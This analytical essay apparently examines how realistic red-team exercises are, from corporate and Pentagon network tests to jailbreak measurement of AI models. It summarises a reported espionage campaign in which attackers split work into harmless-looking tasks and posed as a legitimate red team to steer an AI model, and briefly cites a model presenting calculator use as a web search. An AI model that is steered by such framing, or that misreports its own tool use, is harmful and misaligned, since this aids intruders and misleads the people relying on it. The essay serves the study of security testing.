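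Giving the testers access can't make up for every skill they lack, either. A login saves them the work of obtaining one, but a state's hackers may also know better ways to use it without attracting attention, and the testers can't imitate a technique they have never heard of. The exercise also leaves untested whatever the access allowed them to skip, such as whether the insurer's staff would resist a bribe.

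### Attacks nobody would mount

Defenders who prepare for the strongest possible attacker may spend their money in the wrong place. Real attackers mostly prefer easy methods, as the phishing cases showed. Carlini and colleagues concede that some popular scenarios in their field are unlikely. For example, researchers often study how to make a self-driving car misread a road sign, but few criminals would profit from it.

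A more damaging problem is that a tester can be much stronger than a criminal in one respect and weaker in another. In much image research, the attacker knows everything about the model but may change each pixel only slightly. The phishers who blurred or cropped a company's logo knew nothing about the model but could change the picture as much as they liked. A detector that withstands the researcher's attack could still miss the cropped logo. Carlini and colleagues accept that resistance to small changes does not imply resistance to realistic attacks, but they defend the research by arguing that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too.

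The strong tester usually wins, but defenders would be wrong to discard every defence that lost. Nasr and colleagues defeated several filters that look for malicious text, but still consider them useful against unsophisticated attackers. A filter that stops nine out of ten amateurs saves a company a lot of trouble, and a test that uses only the strongest attacker would not show this benefit. Testing at several levels, from OC3 upwards, is more useful because it shows the company roughly where its defences stop working.

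How strong an attacker the exercise should use depends on what the defender could lose. An AI company whose models a foreign state would spend years trying to steal has good reason to pay for the hardest test it can get. Most of the money the insurer loses to attacks goes to ordinary criminals, so it would probably do better to fix its help desk before spending six months finding out that an intelligence service could read its claims.

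The dominance argument only partly serves its purpose of sparing defenders from having to study their attackers. Defenders don't need to predict which method a gang will choose, but they still need to know what the gang can do. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the testers are stronger in every respect that matters. For example, a team that has read every detection rule may still be worse than a teenage attacker at talking a help desk into resetting a password.

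## How closely red teams resemble real attackers

The four views depend to different degrees on red teams behaving like real attackers. Supporters of threat-led testing depend on it most. They predict that testers left to themselves will drift away from what criminals do, but will drift less if they work from good intelligence. Those who prefer a stronger attacker expect that testers should be able to do everything a criminal can, and more. Atkinson expects a red team and a criminal who choose the same technique to carry it out differently, because there are so many ways to do it. For people who see red teaming as a search for weaknesses, a weakness is real whoever finds it. But the insurer can't fix everything at once, so it still needs to know whether criminals would find the same weaknesses.

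### Tests and attacks in one company's records

Expel monitors its customers' systems for signs of attack, and its analysts sometimes trace an alert to a red team that the customer hired. *When red teams go off the rails, who's at fault?* (Shank and Nahorney, 2026) separates the red-team incidents in Expel's latest annual data from those caused by real attackers and compares the ATT&CK tactics in each group.

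Shank and Nahorney began with cloud infrastructure, the servers and storage that organisations rent in other companies' data centres. Only 2.5% of Expel's incidents happened there, but red teams accounted for 32.2% of those. The two researchers conclude that red teams attack the cloud far more than criminals do.

The two percentages don't quite prove it. Together they mean that red-team activity in the cloud made up about 0.8% of all incidents. Whether that is a lot depends on what share of all Expel's incidents red teams caused, which the post doesn't give. If red teams caused 5% of all incidents, then 16% of their incidents were in the cloud, compared with just under 2% of everyone else's. If they caused 30%, the shares would be 2.7% and 2.4%, nearly the same. The first case is probably closer to the truth, since the post presents the cloud activity as a surprise.

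The comparison of what the intruders did is more useful.

| | More common in red-team incidents | More common in hostile incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | Getting in; gaining higher privileges; moving between machines (red teams only) | Exploring the account; doing damage; controlling malware remotely (attackers only) |
| Laptops, desktops and other endpoints | Stealing credentials, by 17 percentage points | Evading defences, by 13 points; securing lasting access (attackers only); stealing data (attackers only) |

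Some red teams testing cloud systems tried methods that suit an office network, such as attacking the protocol that Windows computers use to share files. Shank and Nahorney suspect that these testers were using their usual methods even though they don't suit the cloud. A criminal with the password to a cloud account may already be able to reach the data from there, without moving to another machine. The criminals in Expel's data spent more effort finding out what the account could access. Others installed common malware or used the victim's servers to mine cryptocurrency.

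The largest gap between red teams and real attackers was in credential theft on endpoints, which red teams did more often. The insurer's testers also stole credentials there. Shank and Nahorney think criminals usually have a working password before they touch a laptop, often because they tricked someone into giving it to them. Attackers deployed malware in 63.9% of the cases where they reached an endpoint, and the access they already had may have been enough for that.

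If this is right, the 39,333 variants that Atkinson counted belong to a kind of attack that testers favour more than criminals do. His argument about coverage would apply equally to other techniques, but an insurer that spends months perfecting its detection of password theft may be preparing more for red-team exercises than for real attacks.

### How far to trust the comparison

Expel can only count the attacks it detects. Its data omits criminals and red teams that steal passwords quietly, so noisy methods are overrepresented for both groups. Testers often use Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool so well known that most security products look for it. Part of the 17-point gap may therefore reflect how easy testers are to catch.

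An action missing from an incident record may still have been planned or carried out. If analysts stop an intruder in the first hour, they never learn whether he would have stolen data. They may also have less reason to keep tracing an incident once the customer confirms that it is a test. If so, later stages would be missing from the records of exercises more often than from those of real attacks.

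Shank and Nahorney give no sample sizes, which matters most for the cloud, where incidents were rare. Suppose Expel recorded 20 hostile incidents there, and one in ten attackers in the cloud moves between machines. There would still be about a 12% chance that none of the 20 incidents included such movement. The differences between red teams and real attackers in the cloud were also fairly small, at around five percentage points.

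The hostile incidents also include a great deal of automated crime, in which nobody chose the victim, whereas a red team usually plays an attacker who chose the target. An exercise that imitates a patient spy ought to look different from the average malware infection, and the customer may have paid for that difference. The post doesn't separate exercises that followed intelligence about particular attackers from other exercises. It therefore supports the first prediction of threat-led testing, that red teams in general differ from criminals in general, but doesn't test the second, that intelligence narrows the gap.

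The incidents also all come from one company's customers. Expel recommends its own annual threat report as a starting point for planning more realistic exercises, so it has some interest in finding that current ones are unrealistic. Still, several of the differences have easily identified causes that are unrelated to how Expel collects its data.

### Rules, habits and pay

Some of the gap comes from the rules of engagement. A team that copied the insurer's customer records to an outside server would cause the harm it was hired to prevent, and no client wants testers to destroy a database to prove they could. Shank and Nahorney accept that such limits are necessary. But if every exercise stops before the data leaves, the client never learns whether anyone would notice it leaving. A client could test this by planting fake records for the testers to steal.

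The rules are a weaker explanation for why testers didn't try to secure lasting access, for example by scheduling a task that restarts their software. Shank and Nahorney suggest that the usual playbooks give it little attention, though some clients may forbid it. Testers may also have little use for it. Unlike a criminal who plans to sell access months later, a red team with a six-week contract and a laptop from the client can log in again if it is cut off.

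Commercial pressure can also make red teams behave less like real attackers. When a red team fails to get in, the client may conclude that its defences are good or that it should have hired a better team. Testers who want to be hired again therefore have a strong reason to get in by any means, including tricks no criminal would bother with. Shank and Nahorney see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that people distort a measure once it becomes their target. They advise clients to be ready to accept a report of "no access obtained", and to tell testers beforehand whether unrealistic tricks will count for or against them.

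They do not compare teams paid on different terms, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. Pressure can also work the other way, as it did for the Chinese tester whose boss wanted the defenders to win. An outside firm whose income depends on its findings and an employee whose company wants to launch on time may depart from realism in opposite directions.

### What military red teams may not do

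Commercial clients rarely publish what they forbid red teams to do. The Pentagon publishes its restrictions in general terms through its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who sponsors red teams that attack military networks during major exercises.

DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* report for fiscal year 2021 compared what intelligence agencies knew about advanced attackers with what the Pentagon's testers could imitate. The most frequent gaps included too little time on the network, a limited set of tools and unrealistic rules of engagement. Exercises and tests usually lasted one or two weeks, whereas the attackers who broke into customers of the software company SolarWinds kept their access for months and erased signs of their presence.

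Commanders also seldom let the red team's attacks have realistic effects, because a disabled network would disrupt the rest of the training. DOT&E warned that this gave troops and their leaders a false sense of confidence. Some systems were off limits to red teams because the Pentagon was storing classified data in commercial clouds under contracts that didn't let it test the suppliers' infrastructure independently.

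By fiscal year 2023, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, the Pentagon's main cloud contracts required such tests, but limited access to the suppliers' infrastructure had still prevented them. The office has also expanded its long campaigns, which in 2021 were, in its words, "more 'part-time' than persistent" because of a staff shortage. In these campaigns, testers work on a network well before an exercise begins, looking for weaknesses slowly enough to avoid attention, and then hand their access to the exercise's red team.

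DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes six campaigns in which testers used access gained at one command to prepare attacks in another part of the world, as a foreign state might. The office also ran nine operations to see whether intruders could get into secure buildings and use that access to reach the networks inside. But commands were still cautious about attacks that might interfere with training, and generally allowed only controlled, low-impact effects. In recent weapons tests, some networks and subsystems were off limits to cyber testing, which the report lists as a shortcoming.

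It also observes that red teams are finding it harder to get into military networks and stay there. Stronger defences or weaker red teams could explain this, and there is evidence for both. In 2023 the office saw better outer defences at several commands, and defenders more often stopped a red team before it reached its goal. But it also reported that the Pentagon's red teams had lost many of their most experienced people over several years and would need years to replace them. Someone who sees only that fewer attacks succeed can't tell which change was responsible.

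The office that oversees the tests is also short-staffed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that staff cuts since May 2025 had limited how deeply and broadly DOT&E could oversee weapons testing, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

Most of these limits make the testers weaker than the attackers they play, so a success is stronger evidence than a failure, because a better attacker with more time would probably have succeeded too. In tests covered by GAO's 2018 review of weapons systems, testers took control of operators' terminals, and one team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. According to AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications, GAO noted that testers did this with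 "nascent to moderate tools and techniques". A foreign intelligence service would presumably have had little trouble doing the same.

A failure by such a team is much weaker evidence, and so is a short list of findings. The Hill's *GAO audit reveals cyber vulnerabilities in US weapons systems* explains that some of the tests were limited in scope or ended early. Security Today's *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports* (2018) quotes GAO's conclusion that the weaknesses the Pentagon knew about were probably "a fraction of total vulnerabilities". Some systems had hardly been tested. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* reports that until around 2014, the offices that developed weapons tried to avoid cyber assessments because they had no security requirements to meet.

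Gekker and colleagues concede that no company can fully imitate the strongest states. The Pentagon's red teams can't routinely do so either, even though the Pentagon has classified intelligence and its own hackers. These limits are a problem for the view that testers should be stronger than any expected attacker.

### An attack no client would commission

In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Suppose thieves with similar backing spend months preparing to attack another exchange, hold sham job interviews to get close to its staff, and then hijack one of its own AI tools.

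A red team could copy most of the individual steps, but probably not the whole operation. Few employers would let testers hold fake job interviews, whether as interviewers or as candidates. Even the European rules for banks, which give testers more time than commercial tests usually do, require only twelve weeks of active attack. The exchange could skip the preparation by giving testers an employee's access, but it would then learn only about its AI tool and not whether its staff could recognise a fake interview.

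Thefts on the scale of Bybit's are too rare to show how attackers usually behave, but they show why Expel's figures are an incomplete guide. Expel counts incidents, so a cryptocurrency miner on a forgotten server counts the same as a theft that could ruin a company. A red team that matched those frequencies exactly would spend most of its time on common attacks and perhaps none on the kind that cost Bybit $1.5 billion. An organisation should ask for a red team that resembles the average attacker if it wants fewer incidents, or the attackers who cause disasters if it mainly fears a single disaster.

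### Finding the same holes

Testers and criminals might behave differently and still find the same weakness. Researchers have studied how often different people find the same software flaw, because governments wanted to know how safe it was to keep a flaw secret for their own use. If others soon find the same flaw, keeping it secret leaves the software's users exposed.

Two studies from 2017 gave quite different estimates of how often separate parties find the same software flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND report by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 exploits for flaws that the software's makers had not known about. It estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used records of more than 4,300 flaws, including many in web browsers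 and Android. It estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

The studies counted different things. RAND studied flaws from a private collection whose owners wanted working attacks, and it counted a rediscovery only if it became public, so it would have missed a spy agency that found one of the flaws and kept quiet. Herr and his co-authors studied flaws that people had reported to software makers, often after searching the same popular programs. Both groups could count only the rediscoveries they could see, so both figures may be too low.

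An unrepaired flaw can also last longer than a year. If the yearly rate stayed constant, others would find about a quarter of the flaws within five years by RAND's figure, and between 56% and 67% by the higher estimates. Attackers will therefore probably not use an obscure flaw within a year of a red team finding it, but they might well use it eventually.

Both estimates are now out of date, because AI systems can search for flaws on their own. In July 2025 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about. The rediscovery wasn't fully independent, because Google's intelligence staff had clues that attackers were preparing to use a flaw. If testers and criminals run similar models on the same code, they should find the same flaws more often than people with different training and habits did in 2017.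 Overlap would also rise because searching has become easier and more people do it. The 2017 percentages are therefore more likely to be too low than too high for software that anyone can examine, though the size of the error is unknown.

They also have little bearing on most of what red teams report, because unknown software flaws are rare in those reports compared with reused passwords and careless help desks. Any intruder who looked in the memory of the insurer's laptop would have found the technician's password without any special talent. But a rediscovery rate cannot show whether a real intruder would ever have been on that laptop.

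### Jailbreaks and ordinary requests

AI companies publish some of what they see users attempt. These attempts differ from those in much red-team research, where a tester writes a clever prompt and checks whether the model gives a forbidden answer.

*Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), a report by Google's threat intelligence group, found that hackers working for governments used its Gemini models mostly for help with research, code and translation. When they tried to get past the safeguards, they used simple methods or jailbreaks they had found online, and Google reports that these failed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) likewise found that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods, without gaining new kinds of attack. OpenAI has also banned accounts that used ChatGPT to write articles and social media posts for influence campaigns.

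*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a more ambitious case, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude models to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless individually. They also posed as a red team, telling Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on a defensive test.

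A jailbreak test could easily miss an attack like this. If a judge examined each answer separately, most would pass, because people with permission routinely ask for help scanning a network or summarising a file. The harm comes from the sequence of requests and the user's purpose. To imitate these attackers, a red team would need to pursue a whole project over many conversations, and the developer would need to judge whether the project succeeded. Microsoft's demonstration of an automated telephone scam came closer to this than a list of forbidden questions does.

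However, the published cases are a poor sample of all misuse. They leave out misuse that the companies didn't notice or chose not to publish, as well as criminals who run open-weight models on their own computers. Someone who knows a reliable jailbreak has good reason to use it discreetly, so the clumsy attempts that Google describes may be common among the published cases partly because they are easy to spot.

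The reports suggest that AI red teams have concentrated on one stage of misuse. These teams test whether the model will answer, but attackers have often found ways of working that give it little reason to refuse.

### Records from the same organisation

Expel compared exercises at some organisations with attacks that may have hit different organisations. Comparing an exercise with a later intrusion at the same organisation would be much more informative, because it would show whether the intruder started where the testers started, used the same weaknesses and set off the same alarms.

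Financial regulators are well placed to compare exercises with real intrusions. In the EU, firms subject to DORA have to report major incidents as well as undergo tests, so the authorities receive both kinds of record. For each firm, a regulator could count the steps that the exercise and the intrusion had in common, then repeat the count with each exercise paired with another firm's intrusion. If the true pairs had no more in common than the mismatched ones, the exercises would show what attackers do in general but nothing particular to the firm tested. Regulators could also check whether the overlap was greater for threat-led tests than for ordinary ones, which Expel's data can't show.

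Repairs would complicate the count. Once the insurer has cleared the technician's password from the laptops, no intruder can use it, so a lack of overlap between the weaknesses used by the red team and the intruder might mean that the exercise worked. A fairer comparison would include only weaknesses that were still open when the intruder arrived. Some should be, because British firms often need six to twelve months to finish their repairs. But firms tend to fix the most dangerous weaknesses first, so those that remain may be the ones that matter least to attackers. The clearest comparison would come from intrusions that were already under way, unnoticed, during the exercise. These are bound to be rare, and an organisation that discovers one will be reluctant to share it.

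AI companies could collect the evidence much faster. They have records of what their red teams tried before a model's release and what users tried afterwards, often on nearly the same system, and these attempts far outnumber any bank's intrusions. They would have to describe both sets of attempts in the same terms and include a random sample of those they caught, not just the selected cases in their published reports. They wouldn't have to release anyone's conversations, because a table of how often red teams and users tried each method would be enough.

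## What a success rate says about attacks that were not tried

Even a red team that behaves exactly like real attackers can try only a few of the attacks those attackers might use, so defenders must decide how far the results apply to the rest. Supporters of threat-led testing expect the results to apply to similar attacks by the same criminals. Those who prefer a stronger tester expect them to apply to attacks by anyone weaker. Atkinson expects them to apply to little else unless defenders know why they detected an attack.

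AI red teams have tried harder than other red teams to quantify their results. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attack goals that a judge decides the team achieved. If a team sends a chatbot 500 harmful requests and gets harmful answers to 20 of them, the rate is 4%. That rate depends on the choice of requests, the number of tries and the judge, as well as on the chatbot itself.

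### An estimate and what it estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with an imaginary medical trial. After three years, 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive, compared with 40% on the standard one. These percentages describe the people in the trial, but doctors want to know the survival rate among everyone they might treat. The trial result is an estimate of that unknown rate, which is called the estimand. Nobody would compare three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another. According to the paper, AI researchers often make comparisons of that kind without noticing, because they never say what their success rates estimate.

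The remedy they propose is a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

- a success criterion, which defines the answers that count as harmful
- a distribution of goals, which describes what attackers ask for and how often
- the conditions, such as the attacker's knowledge, resources and access

The conditions of an attack, the attackers' goals, and how common each goal is together define a probability that a test can estimate. An ordinary attacker model covers the conditions and some of the goals, but it rarely includes how common each goal is.

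In practice, a team has to replace the distribution of goals with a list of requests, and the list may be a poor substitute. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests that other researchers had written to match AI companies' usage policies. Some asked for tips on using adult dating apps or about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of ten requests about political activities, one would clearly have led a model to break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were harmless. The researchers who wrote the requests had reported success rates above 80% in this category for two OpenAI models as evidence of weak safeguards, but a model that answers harmless questions is working properly.

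### One success in 392 tries

Most attack success rates count goals, not attempts. If a tester sends the same request many times and gets one harmful answer, the goal counts as achieved. When each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

A request that works 1% of the time therefore has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

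Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a published comparison of two jailbreak methods. The researchers who ran the comparison reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for an older one. But they collected 392 answers to each request with their own method and picked the one that looked most harmful, while they collected only one answer per request with the older method. The two percentages estimate different quantities, so they don't show which method is better.

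The formula works for a single request but not for an average over many. Two chatbots could each give harmful answers to 20% of 100 requests when each request is tried once. If one always answers the same 20 and refuses the other 80, asking again gains nothing. If the other has a 20% chance of answering any request, someone who asks 49 times will almost certainly get an answer to every one. A test with one try per request can't distinguish these chatbots. In experiments on two older Meta models, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the one-try rate stayed near 20% under most settings. The rate over 49 tries rose under settings that made the answers more varied, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

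Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated the 160 plain requests, without any jailbreak, 50 times each on one of these models. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The researchers who wrote the list had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, also counting the best of about 50 tries. The two teams used different judges, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than five points, though Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most answers. Even so, the result shows that anyone who claims success for a new jailbreak over many tries should first check how well plain repetition does.

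In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times to each of five small open-weight models. One model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. For the most resistant model, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

The success rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets, so neither end of these ranges is the true rate for every attacker. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can try as often as the hardware allows. If a company closes an account after five suspicious requests, an attacker using a request that works 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of success. The threat model should therefore include the limit on tries. A company can make an attack less likely to succeed by lowering that limit, without changing the AI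 model.

Unequal limits can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared eight attacks on three open-weight models. On one model, an attack that could use up to 25 answers per request scored 32 percentage points higher than an attack that used only one. When the researchers allowed each attack five answers, the first scored 50 points lower than the second. They also changed how the first attack searched, so the limit may not explain the whole reversal.

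### When the judge is wrong

Checking thousands of answers by hand takes too long, so most researchers use a program, often another language model, as the judge. It makes two kinds of mistake, missing some successful attacks and counting some failures as successes. If the true success rate is α, the rate a team should expect to report is:

reported rate = (share of successes recognised) × α + (share of failures miscounted) × (1 − α)

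Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe systems and a judge that is equally accurate on both. The error rates in this table follow from their figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Successes the judge recognises | 76% | 90% |
| Failures the judge counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

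For System B, the formula gives 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. A customer would probably choose System A, although the two systems differ only in the mistakes the judge makes about them. In one real case, researchers who tested an older Claude model noticed that their judges often mistook one of its safe ways of responding for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

The distortion can be much worse when attacks seldom succeed. If the true rate is 0.1% and the judge recognises 90% of successes but counts 1% of failures as successes, the team will report about 1.1%, about eleven times the true rate. A team can correct for this by checking a sample of answers by hand, estimating both error rates for each system and solving the formula for α. At very low success rates, though, the sample has to be large, because a small error in the estimated share of miscounted failures can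 be bigger than the rate the team wants to measure.

Nguyen and colleagues found that two judges gave very different success rates for an attack that translated requests into languages the models knew less well. The rate was 96% under a simple judge that counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% under a language model that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. The researchers read final answers from one of the three models and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. They had no independent set of correct verdicts, so they can't give either judge's error rate, but the simple judge was plainly counting many failures as successes.

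Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that mistakes 1% of failures for successes has a 63% chance of reporting at least one success in 100 failed tries. When Nguyen and colleagues sent each plain request to a model 100 times, the simple judge reported success on every request, while the language model judge reported it on half. If the judge that Angell and colleagues used made one such mistake in every 100,000 answers, then over 10,000 tries per request it would report a false success on almost 10% of the requests that the model always refused. That could explain a good part of a rise to 17.9%, but not a rise to 74%.

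### What 300 failures rule out

When all of a red team's attacks fail, the team can still put an upper limit on the success rate. If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, 300 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%. Dividing three by the number of failed attempts gives nearly the same limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

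A limit of 1% still allows 10,000 successful attacks if attackers make a million attempts. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the team would need about three million attempts with no successes.

The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent and that the team chooses them as real attackers would. Suppose that 5% of real attempts use a method the team never thought of, and it works 60% of the time. Attackers then succeed in at least 3% of their attempts, three times the supposed limit, and another 3,000 tests of the familiar methods wouldn't reveal this. The team also learns much less from 300 rewordings of one idea than from 300 separate ideas, because a filter that blocks one rewording will probably block most of the others.

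Red teams rarely choose attacks at random, since they look for whatever is most likely to work. The limit can still hold if their attacks are at least as likely to succeed as those of real attackers, because the attackers' success rate then can't be higher than the team's. This is the dominance argument in statistical form, and it depends on the same premises about the tester's strength and effort. The team would also have to count each campaign as one attempt, even if the tester sends 300 messages and learns from each refusal before giving up.

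Network security tests usually include too few attacks for this method. If the insurer tried ten randomly chosen variants of a password theft and all ten raised an alert, the same calculation would show that as many as 26% of the variants could still go unnoticed. The insurer can learn more by reading its detection rule, but AI testers seldom have an equivalent and can rarely explain why a jailbreak worked.

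### Forecasting from a small test

A chatbot may answer billions of requests, so a failure too rare to appear in testing can still happen every day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic and two research institutions, developed a way to forecast such failures. They measured how likely each test request was to produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet produced one. Among requests that a model almost always refuses, some have a one in a thousand chance of producing a harmful answer, and others one in a billion.

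They then studied how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. They found that −log Q(n) often shrinks by about the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. In a simplified example, the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. In base-10 logarithms, −log Q(n) has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000, which correspond to chances of about one in 460 and one in 60. A developer could then use a test that produced no harmful answers to predict the risk of getting them from a larger number of requests. The actual method fits a line to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

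To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write large numbers of requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 requests from a test of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, the smallest of which was 100 requests, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest single request were that close. About a third of those forecasts were too low, the more dangerous kind of error.

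A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten can help a developer decide whether to strengthen a safeguard, but it is much less useful for showing that a risk is below an exact limit. Most of these experiments also measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little computation, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test, while forecasting from a test to billions of real requests would mean extrapolating much further.

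The method also assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests and that attackers don't adapt. This is reasonable for people who ask a question once and leave. But an attacker who finds a request that works one time in 50 has no reason to replace it with a random one. If he sends it 50 more times, he has a 64% chance of at least one success, and he can then share the request with others. He increasingly sends the riskiest requests, but the forecast is still calculated as if he chose them at random.

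Small changes in wording can greatly change an attack's chance of success. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get round any safeguard. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 model rose from less than one in a million to 19% with the most dangerous rewording. An attacker who tried a few phrasings and kept the best would soon succeed more often than forecast. Similarly, the adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues used on jailbreak defences succeeded more often than the developers' own tests had suggested.

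Angell and colleagues also found a way to measure the underlying probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain repetition needs. They altered each model internally so that it gave harmful answers more often, and then corrected for the alteration. If the altered model gives an answer 100 times as often as the original does, that answer counts as one hundredth of an answer. The method works only for someone with access to the inside of the model. The researchers also used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they divided the requests at random, so rewordings of the same request almost certainly ended up in both groups, which made the prediction easier than it would be for unfamiliar requests.

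In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out that a program that searches for failures "forfeits the probabilistic interpretation", meaning that the share of its prompts that make a model fail no longer indicates how common such prompts are. Their alternative starts with random prompts from a fixed recipe and narrows them down in stages, keeping track of the probability. If three stages each keep the worst 10%, the remaining prompts represent 0.1% of what the recipe produces.

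The researchers used this to study extremely long and repetitive answers, which are expensive to produce, and in some cases needed only 200 evaluations. But the recipe builds prompts from word fragments, and few users would type anything like them. Eshra and colleagues therefore offer their probabilities as a common standard for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users would see the problem. The probabilities also varied widely between recipes.

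### Replaying real conversations

An AI company can test a new model on requests that users have already made, instead of inventing a distribution of requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI takes users' conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply. A grader then counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model to see how well the simulated results predicted the real ones.

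They compared the replayed conversations with OpenAI's usual test on requests that had previously made its models misbehave, which is closer to red teaming. For the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered and whose rates changed substantially, the replayed conversations correctly predicted a rise or fall 92% of the time, while the difficult requests did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. Difficult requests are good for finding failures, but here they were poor evidence even of whether a failure would become more or less common.

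For GPT-5.4, replaying conversations did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it usually did better where the rates changed. Its worst forecast was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator but present this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and there were 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real settings, some of which they have since corrected.

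Simulations usually miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. A recorded attacker was responding to the old model, so replaying the conversation shows how the new model answers the attacker's last message, but not what the attacker would have tried next.

If a company wants to know about jailbreaks specifically, a random sample of recorded attempts would come much closer to meeting the conditions for the rule of three than a list of attacks from research papers. The sample would still describe last month's attackers, and attackers who adapt to the new model will succeed more often than it suggests.

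### Estimating what nobody has found yet

Testers can also use their successful attacks to estimate how much they have missed. The statistician I. J. Good published the idea in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and six species appear only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is roughly 6 in 100. A larger share of species seen only once suggests that more species are still unseen.

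In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme applied this to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many generated inputs to find faults. The estimate gives the chance that the next input will reveal something new, which is at least as high as the chance that it will reveal a new vulnerability. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, object that this describes the fuzzer's inputs, not what people do with the software. They propose instead dividing the number of defects that users have reported exactly once by the total number of user reports, which estimates the chance that the next user will meet a defect nobody has reported.

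This estimate is an upper limit only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the average estimate was 29.3% and the average true chance was 27.7%, but in almost half of the runs the estimate was lower than the true chance. A developer with only one set of reports can't know whether the estimate from it is too low.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure that holds with a chosen level of confidence, however often the tester checks it. The method works like a gambler repeatedly betting that this chance is already below, say, 10%. The gambler loses money whenever a new kind of failure appears and gains a little whenever none does. If the chance were above 10%, large winnings would be very unlikely, so the tester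 can stop once the gambler has won enough.

The researchers tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions in which AI systems wrote software for people. They had a language model describe the failures and grouped the descriptions into 538 kinds. At the start, about 15% of sessions contained a failure of a kind not yet seen. On average, a tester had to examine 3,045 sessions before the method could confirm, with 95% confidence, that that share had fallen below 10%. Few red teams could make that many attempts by hand, and most would want a limit far below 10%.

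Applying this to a red team's findings is harder still. Suppose that testers record 200 successful jailbreaks, and 12 kinds of weakness appear only once. The estimated chance that the next success will exploit a new kind of weakness is 12/200, or 6%. This works only if the testers keep choosing attacks in the same way and record every success. Most red teams deliberately move on once they have found a weakness, and their reports list each one once. Every finding is then unique, so the estimate is 100% however thorough the team was. If a team instead keeps using its favourite method, its findings will repeat and the estimate will fall towards zero, even if other attackers could quickly find something new.

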